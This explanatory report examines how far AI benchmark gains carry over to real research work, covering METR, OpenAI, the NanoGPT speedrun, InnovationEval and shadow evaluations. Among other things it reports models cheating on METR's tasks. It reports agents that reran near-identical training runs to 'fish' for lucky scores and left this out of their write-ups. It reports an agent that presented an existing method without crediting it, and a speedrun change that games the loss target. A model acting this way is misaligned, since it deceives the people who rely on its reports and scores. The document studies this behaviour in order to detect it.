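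### Whether the gap has narrowed

METR's data show no sign that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates narrowed up to late 2025. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release, and it reverses for one of the three projects.

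A growing gap in points between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate wouldn't show that code quality had failed to improve. If maintainers always accepted half of the code that passed, a rise in the test score from 40% to 70% would widen the gap from 20 points to 35. The reasons for rejection are more encouraging. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many submissions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, so a higher test score doesn't guarantee better code quality.

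All five models are now old, and as of late November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, included no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest substitute comes from Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from their own projects. The maintainers specified which faults would stop them from merging a solution, and a solution with any such fault scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how much of a weighted list of requirements it meets.

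Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The last score is low largely because Cognition selected the hardest tasks. The first two scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50, if the model did best at the same reasoning setting on both sets. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the same solutions passed the functional tests alone, so their results can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

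A strong 2026 model still made mistakes of this type. One task was to make a program print all its warnings through a single function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had listed this as a fault that would block a merge.

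Two studies of AI-written code in everyday use also found extra work for people or agents after the code was written. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 merged human ones from the same open-source projects and period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. Agents may have taken on different kinds of work, though, and the same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes to its own changes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Coding productivity rose, but a bottleneck in review kept part of the gain from reaching the firms' software output.

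### Where people are the worse scorers

Maintainers also miss things that a program would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 such changes that projects had merged, only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and nine produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Timing the code, as RE-Bench does to score its kernel task, would have exposed those nine. The tests that came with the changes were little help to reviewers because 17 of 28 also passed on the old, slow code.

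FrontierCode checks for this last problem, for bugs in general and not only for speed, by running the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. *SWE-Gate* (2026) goes further by turning reviewers' demands, such as compatibility with existing code, into separate automated checks. Many repairs that passed its functional tests did not meet those demands. So some of what METR's reviewers did by hand in 2025 can be automated, once someone has worked out what a good reviewer would object to.

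All of this evidence concerns the quality of software. In the earlier formula for how far a benchmark overstates research ability, it helps estimate m, the part that comes from incomplete grading. METR's adjusted figures would put m at about 0.24 for the five models it tested. The evidence provides no estimate of u, the success rate on work that a program can't score at all. The grapheme issue gave the agent the function's name, its three inputs and a link to related code, and the project had already decided that it wanted the function. METR's reviewers could also compare the result with a finished human solution. A researcher deciding whether an odd result deserves another month of work usually has no such specification and no finished answer to check against.

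## Time horizons compared with judgment tasks and with work inside AI companies

In November 2026, METR and OpenAI each published data on whether skill at tasks a program can score carries over to other research work. METR gave models tasks that need judgment, and its researchers graded some of the results. OpenAI counted how often agents succeeded at jobs its researchers gave them.

### Longer horizons, in uncertain units

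METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February explains that METR needed longer tasks because most of those behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less. For the November 20 update, Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks that still had checkable answers. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

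The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although some people failed, some tasks had only a few attempts, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it had, the human times on those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

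The same proportional increase in human time also adds more difficulty for AI systems at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

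### Messy tasks

METR had looked for a difference between tidy and untidy work as early as 2025, in the paper that introduced the time horizon. The paper listed 16 "messiness" factors that tend to make real work harder than a benchmark task. Some concern the situation, such as whether the agent has limited resources, can make an irreversible mistake, or has to coordinate with others in real time. Others concern feedback. For example, the instructions may not spell out how the work will be scored, or it may be hard to tell whether an action caused an improvement. Each task got one messiness point for every factor present.

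Among tasks that took people equally long, the models' success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. Yet models improved over time at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

This is fairly good evidence that progress carries over to somewhat messier tasks, but METR's tasks covered only the tidier end of the scale. The average messiness score was about 3 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. One of the 16 factors was that a program alone could not score the task. METR had built its suite from tasks that a program could score, so it could learn very little about that factor from the analysis.

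METR's tasks also involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, as METR (2026) points out in a January note on the limits of time horizons. A three-year horizon on these tasks would not show whether an AI system could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback that a manager normally gives.

### Designing an evaluation and rating an argument

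The November update included two tasks that depend much more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. A designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and guess how models might score well without that ability. This is a good example of research without quick feedback, because it may take months of running the evaluation on many models to find out whether the guess was right.

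Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements conflict if "above the bar" means that METR would want to use the design. Both can be true if the bar is lower, since a design might be competent and still not be worth the weeks METR would need to build it.

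These grades can't yield a doubling time because, although "borderline above" ranks higher than "clearly below", the distance between them isn't defined. The grades also can't be used to predict whether the next year will bring designs that METR's staff would choose over their own. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task may have used the dataset of rated conceptual arguments from METR's September test of Opus 5.5. People need to rate the arguments in a dataset like this only once. After that, a program can score any model by comparing its ratings with theirs, even though the subject is philosophy.

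Scoring models against human ratings makes the test easy to repeat, but a model that saw a flaw the raters had missed would lose marks for it. This matters little as long as models agree with the raters less often than other people do, but it would matter a lot for a model that agreed more often. Developers could also use a large set of rated arguments as a source of rewards in training, which could raise the score without making models any better at the philosophical questions that nobody has rated.

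Recognizing a good argument is also less work than producing one, just as scoring an evaluation is less work than designing it. METR's two tasks test different parts of research judgment, and in November models fell short on both, including the one that looks easier.

Epoch AI has some evidence that faster progress on some checkable tasks doesn't automatically spread to others. WeirdML V2 was the one metric on which it found no speed-up, and that benchmark gives models no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that metric, so it could have missed a change.

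### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

METR's judgment tasks are still tests, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) covers work that researchers needed done anyway. On delegated tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March.

The average combines very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and the code for it must be correct and fast.

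These figures don't show agents doing worst on work that nothing can check. Agents failed three times in four on inference code, even though a program can test whether the code gives the right output and time how fast it runs, much as RE-Bench does in its kernel task. Part of the gap between benchmarks and company work must therefore come from something other than whether a program can check the work, such as the size of the codebase or knowledge that only the company's engineers have. A benchmark of small, self-contained tasks would not measure these difficulties even if it scored every task perfectly.

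OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) explains how the company judged success. It used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts work into categories. The classifier considered tasks whose outcomes it could find. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need.

Like benchmarks, this method leaves out tasks whose outcomes can't be scored, but it does so after the agent has finished instead of before it starts. If the November figure was calculated the same way, it covers only tasks with a findable outcome. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome. A 46% success rate on the other 70 would mean about 32 successes. The success rate for all 100 tasks could then be anywhere from about 32%, if every unclear case was a failure, to about 62%, if every one was a success.

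Researchers also choose what to delegate, which biases the figure. They tend to give an agent tasks they expect it to complete, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, so the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability.

A change in the mix of work can have the opposite effect. Suppose researchers delegate only the two kinds of work above, and agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and 25% of the other tasks. If the checks make up 10% of all tasks, the overall success rate is about 30%. If they make up 40%, it is about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI found that the use of agents to monitor runs grew notably between January and August. It measured use in tokens, not tasks, so the data don't show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from such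 a change.

Counting only unassisted success makes agents look less useful than they are. Over the six months before the September post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A researcher might spend a minute writing a one-sentence correction and save an afternoon of work, but the task would no longer count as unassisted. This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern", able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's definition, the system only has to work under human direction.

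The researchers clearly find agents useful. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher can tolerate many failures if they are easy to notice and waste little time. A failure that looks like a success does much more harm, but both kinds count the same in a success rate.

OpenAI sorted agent use with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Use grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The company's success rates therefore cover very little of the work that benchmarks leave out because it can't be scored. They show that s in the earlier formula is lower on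 real engineering than on benchmark tasks, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about u, the success rate on unscorable work.

### Naam's ratios

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) challenges forecasts that extend METR's trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the OpenAI figures and Google's internal data on its Gemini 4 Argon model. He argues that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks toward cut-and-dried tasks, and that the resulting time horizons are tens of times longer than those for work inside the companies.

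The calculation starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. Naam converts a model's ECI score into the time horizon that METR would be expected to measure for it, then divides by the horizon seen inside the company:

ratio = horizon predicted from the index / horizon inside the company.

At 80% success, the benchmark horizon of the model that each company's data describe is 33 times the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable models as of September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, are 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' internal horizons.

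Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it finds that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings are compatible with a short time horizon on work inside the company.

#### The index

Naam's post responds to three criticisms, the first of which is that ECI might not be the ideal measure. Indirect estimates were attractive in mid-2026 because direct ones were hard to get. METR's old suite was nearly saturated. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's many attempts to cheat.

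A time horizon grows exponentially as the index rises, so converting a score to a horizon turns a modest error in the score into a large error in hours. If every four points on an index doubled the horizon, a model whose score was eight points too high would get a horizon four times too long.

METR's November measurement provides a check on the ratio of 133. It put the best public models at up to 27 hours, almost the same as Naam's 26.7, but at 50% success rather than 80%. In METR's 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which would make it about 5.4 hours here. Dividing that by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 27. METR's new tasks differ from those behind the conversion, so the two ratios needn't agree exactly, but a fivefold difference is too large to ignore. The model-matched ratio of 33 is much closer to 27.

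The gap is smaller at 50% success, the level METR usually quotes. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their internal 50% horizon is roughly that long or a little shorter. METR's 27 hours is about 7 to 14 times as long. That is still a large gap, but "tens of times" is accurate only at 80% success.

#### Impossible tasks

The ratios differ because success rates inside OpenAI fall more gradually as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon at OpenAI is at least ten times the 80% horizon, compared with five times in METR's 2025 paper. Agents fail surprisingly often at short tasks, which suggests that many failures have little to do with task length.

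One likely cause is that some tasks are impossible, a criticism that Naam also addresses. Benchmark builders try to remove broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. If a share c of delegated tasks is impossible and the agent succeeds at the rest with probability p, its measured success rate is (1 − c)p. With c = 0.15, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall.

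The table shows the effect on a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on tasks that can be done. The table uses the same kind of logistic curve that METR fits.

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 8.8 hours | 86 minutes |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
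| 20% | 5.5 hours | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its true length and the 50% horizon to two thirds. If 20% are impossible, the agent can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. A fairly ordinary share of impossible requests could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80%, but much less of the gap at 50%.

Whether such failures should count depends on what the figure is for. A human expert would fail at these tasks too, so the failures reveal little about how an agent compares with a person. But a good colleague would come back after an hour and explain why the bug can't exist. A scorer that checks only for a completed task would fail an agent that did this, just as it would fail one that kept trying for six hours or invented a bug. Noticing that a task is hopeless is part of research judgment, but an agent gets no credit for it in METR's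 horizons or in a simple success rate.

Fithian's result is another reason not to rely heavily on internal horizons of 9 or 12 minutes, because they fall in the range where METR's tasks hardly get harder as they get longer. If company tasks behave the same way, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 2 or to 30. With the same benchmark horizon, the ratio would then change from 33 to about 200 or about 13.

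#### Differences between companies

The remaining criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. That could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models anywhere with agents at OpenAI and Google, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare each company's model with its own performance inside that company.

There is also no internal time horizon to compare for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate is a rate of improvement, and it applies to the kind of task that benchmarks already cover. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, a decision Naam calls irresponsible.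 METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters have nonetheless given the estimate much weight. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Largely because of the estimate, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Meeting that standard requires choosing questions and judging results, so the forecast depends on skills that neither METR's horizons nor its estimate for Anthropic measures directly.

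#### Pace as well as level

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Results on the two-to-four-hour tasks suggest otherwise. The success rate on these tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which raises the odds of success from 0.30 to 0.85. If success falls with task length as steeply as in METR's 2025 paper, that corresponds to a horizon about 3.4 times as long. METR's trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, gives a factor of 3.8 over the seven months from March to October. If the 46% figure describes October, then agents inside OpenAI improved almost as fast as METR's trend. If success falls less steeply, as OpenAI's short 80% horizon suggests, they improved faster.

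The changing mix of delegated work could have produced some of that rise, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it resembles METR's 2025 finding that success on messy tasks was lower but improved at a similar pace. If company work lags benchmarks by a constant factor of ten, a doubling every 3.6 months means a delay of about a year. If company work also improves more slowly, the delay keeps growing.

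Impossible tasks shorten the measured horizon, but they don't slow its growth if their share of all tasks stays the same. That share may grow, however, if researchers who trust their agents more give them more tasks that could turn out to be impossible. In the table, raising the share from 5% to 15% shortens the 80% horizon from 86 minutes to 24. That would cancel more than six months of progress at METR's rate, so the internal horizon would appear to stay flat while the agents got much better.

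## Scorable targets that need a new idea: the NanoGPT speedrun and InnovationEval

Standard techniques are enough to reach some scorable targets. Once people have exhausted those techniques, the next gain may require an invention, even though a program can still grade every attempt. Such a task is half open-ended, because what counts as an answer is fixed but the agent has to work out how to reach it.

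### The speedrun and its human records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. Contestants start from the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters. They may change the model's structure, the low-level code and the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of text).

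Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, substantially adapted techniques made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale invention accounts for only about 14% of the progress.

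One of those inventions was the optimizer Muon, which the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. By then contestants had caught up with published research, and a third of the later records were inventions.

Finding an idea that worked was slow. In July, METR (2026) published interviews with two prolific contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." One record came from about three days of trying some 30 ideas over a Christmas break. The idea that worked, a new form of attention, made training 3.1% faster.

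### What agents have achieved

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized autoresearch, a simple way to put agents on this kind of problem. The agent may edit a single file to improve a single metric, and each experiment has a fixed time limit (Fortune, 2026). Karpathy tried it on nanochat, his own well-tuned code for training a model of GPT-2 quality, rather than on the speedrun. Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found around 20 improvements, according to Data Science Dojo. Together they cut the training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (adlrocha, *Auto-research*).

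Most of the known changes are adjustments to settings. Garry's List shows 15 changes that the agent kept from 83 experiments, including a smaller batch size, a longer cooldown at the end of training and new learning rates. The agent also noticed that one part of nanochat lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission its human maintainers had missed.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, entered agents in a separate track of the speedrun. Contestants in this track may change only the optimizer, the model's starting values and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline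 of 2,990.

Other tests have produced very different figures. Intology, whose agent shares credit for one speedrun record, built NanoGPT-Bench from five months of human progress on the speedrun. Coding agents recovered 9.3% of that progress, mostly by tuning settings. They had about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU machine and no internet access.

In July, METR gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, to improve on record 78. The two best made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs on the optimizer track with 18 models. The best model closed more than four fifths of the gap to the human record.

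| Test | Where agents started | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Public optimizer track, with access to human records | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for people |
| NanoGPT-Bench | Human records from five months earlier, no internet | 9.3% of human progress |
| METR, July | Record 78, at 85.56 seconds | About 1.5% less training time |
| Prime Intellect, August | Tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, no internet | 81.7% of the gap to 2,600 steps |

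Much of the difference comes from the starting point. In the last two tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by about 8% from Prime Intellect's baseline, but cut training time by only about 1.5% from record 78 on METR's track. Steps and seconds aren't the same measure, but a larger gain from the baseline makes sense because it still lacked many known improvements, whereas the 77 earlier records had already used the easier ones.

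METR compared the agents' results with the cost of human work. It estimates that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make training 1% faster. By that standard, Opus 4.8 was as cost-effective as a person up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300. METR calls this budget the expenditure horizon. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speedup takes only $1,000 of human work, they shrink to $120 and $160.

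The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs." One rejected change stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. This helps the model reach that target but is of little use to anyone training another model.

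### New ideas or copied records

The agents' win over the human baseline in May is weak evidence of invention, because the agents could read the human records and proposals. People had overtaken the agents before the last session. Elie Bakouch of Prime Intellect (2026) writes in *the era of (auto) research* that the company then restarted them with the latest human records. The agents' best result before the restart was 3,037 steps.

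The winning recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had proposed. Claude found it only because the restarted process downloaded that proposal, which Prime Intellect calls an unfair advantage. The agents themselves therefore contributed at most the last 60 steps, or 2%. About 20 of those came from pruning and retuning the recipe.

Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. However, the agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have abandoned methods that would have worked.

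The August runs are a better test of whether agents rely on copying, because the agents had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 went from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap to the latest human claim of 2,600. Agents can therefore make large gains without reading other contestants' latest code. GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps in August, compared with 2,950 in May, when it could draw on human records. But in May it also had much more time and some human help, while its August run lasted about a day.

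A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training. METR saw this when it started some agents from record 12, set in November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, then named one that people added two records later. METR discarded those runs as evidence and used record 78 instead, after checking that the models showed no knowledge of later records.

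None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones, and most models found similar ingredients. The stronger models differed from the weaker ones in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline tests, went back to rejected ideas after changing the recipe, and removed additions that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. So this scorable task measures part of research judgment, the ability to choose experiments and interpret their results.

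Human contestants also relied mostly on known ideas, so a small sample of agent records with no new ideas is hard to interpret. By April 2026 the official history listed four records credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, and METR classed none of them as inventions. If a third of recent human records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. The August runs are stronger evidence because there were so many of them, although "fundamentally new" is a stricter standard than METR's category of invention. The gains look real in repeated measurements, but agents have found nothing on the speedrun comparable to Muon.

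### InnovationEval

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test for invention more directly. As *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes, an agent has to develop a new method of post-training, the further training that a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The agent comes up with ideas, implements them, analyzes the results and decides when to stop. Its method should beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch AI compares the gain with that of a human method published after the model's training data ends.

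The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that has never solved a problem gets no reward to learn from. But a failed program usually produces feedback, such as an error message. SDPO adds that feedback to the model's input and has the same model recompute the probabilities for each token of its attempt. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the feedback, so a single failure can provide a correction at every token.

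GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They were free to find any method, so SDPO served only as a yardstick:

share of human gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

Sol's share was 15%, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to.

A more generous reading gives Sol 35% by ignoring how much its method slowed training. With invented numbers, suppose the baseline scores 50 and SDPO scores 60 after ten hours of training. A slow method that eventually reaches 53.5 has achieved 35% of that 10-point gain. If it had reached only 51.5 after ten hours, its share at equal training time is 15%. The lower figure also excludes improvements that didn't come from the method itself. It is fairer for a company with a limited supply of GPUs, which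 could use the extra hours to train longer with the baseline.

SDPO is a demanding standard, though, because it is one published success, and the comparison leaves out all the human projects that used as much computing and found nothing. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of it, so the two models' failure to match it doesn't show that they were worse than most researchers. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with more methods.

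### How repeated runs inflate a score

Both models reported better results than their methods justified. Random choices in training make scores vary slightly between runs of the same method. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical runs and benefited from the lucky ones. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

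This resembles the best-of-k method that agents used on RE-Bench, but an agent that writes 16 different kernels and submits the fastest does end up with a faster kernel. An agent that trains with the same method 16 times and reports the best score has only selected a favorable measurement, and the method is no better than before.

The August speedrun rules show how large the effect can be. To claim a record, an agent had to train eight times on fixed random seeds, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose the margin so that a recipe with a true average loss of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. If losses follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run. If the agent could submit its best single run instead of the average, each run of that recipe would have about a 14% chance of getting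 below 3.27859, and the chance that at least one of eight did would be roughly 70% (1 − 0.86^8).

A program can fix this if its builder anticipates it. Prime Intellect's agents could not change the seeds or the script that checked their claims. METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. This was practical because one speedrun takes less than two minutes, but repeating a long post-training run 40 times could cost more than the original project.

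### Models that already knew the method

While Epoch AI was preparing its results, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorized its details. Their results could therefore show whether the idea was the only thing missing, but not whether they would have invented the method.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original paper's result. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, but that model fell short too. A lack of ideas therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores of Sol and Fable 5. Getting a known method to work is also difficult, even with a score to guide each attempt.

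These results don't fit a simple division between scorable tasks that are easy for agents and unscorable tasks that are hard. They also show that a person sometimes has to read an agent's write-up as well as check its score. Sol and Fable 5 described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. As Owen and Bye point out, the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking each statement against the logs would not have been enough, and someone had to judge what was missing.

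The improvement from Astra's method was real, so rerunning the method on fresh seeds would not have revealed its origin. Astra never mentioned SDPO when it presented the method. The researchers traced the method through its resemblance to SDPO and the record of Astra's work, which included a search for "SDPO" in the starting code. They also knew which paper to look for, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work on a new problem would first have to find out whether such a paper existed.

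## Research questions graded by the people who had already studied them

Conferences already grade research that has no numerical score, so a developer can test an AI system by submitting papers it wrote for peer review. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues argued that peer review is too unreliable for this purpose. They instead gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

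### What an acceptance is worth

Two AI systems got papers past reviewers in 2025. One was AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes how the system starts from a topic area, proposes ideas, runs experiments along several branches and writes a complete paper. Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other system was Intology's Zochi. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

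Kirgis and colleagues give several reasons to discount such acceptances. Conferences use software to match papers to reviewers, and many reviewers know little about the paper's subject. NeurIPS doesn't ask reviewers to check every line. Acceptance also depends heavily on chance, as the experiments with two NeurIPS committees showed.

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of all papers and half of the accepted ones. If both committees accepted the same share of papers, that share was about a quarter, and the second committee alone accepted about an eighth of all papers. It therefore accepted about one in six of the papers that the first had rejected. If decisions are independent, a developer with three papers of that standard has about a 42% chance of getting at least one accepted, and a developer with ten has about an 84% chance. Really bad papers would do worse, because some of the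 rejected papers in the experiments were near misses.

Readers can't interpret an acceptance without knowing how many papers the developer submitted. Sakana AI submitted three, but other developers can leave their failures unreported, and producing one more paper costs little. The flood of such papers may also make reviewing worse. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* warns that it could overwhelm a system already under strain.

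Blind review has one advantage over asking the experts, because reviewers who don't know which papers an AI system wrote can't mark them down for being AI-written.

### The two questions

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the research question from a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer or recall it from training. The researchers who wrote that paper have spent months on the problem, and they grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

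Kirgis and colleagues chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break down a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behavior, into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent had to produce a method for doing this, evidence on whether the traits combine independently, and a test on a behavior it had not directly trained the model to show.

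The other paper was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data like patient records. TabPFN reads a set of labeled examples along with the new cases and needs no further training. Its accuracy can fall without warning if the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that could detect a fall in accuracy without the right answers for the new cases, and that would ignore harmless changes in the data. The agent also had to explain why its approach suited this kind of model in particular.

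A program can measure how well such an alarm works. But the agent had to decide which data to test it on, which methods to compare it with and what the results showed. InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe, instead supplied a baseline to beat.

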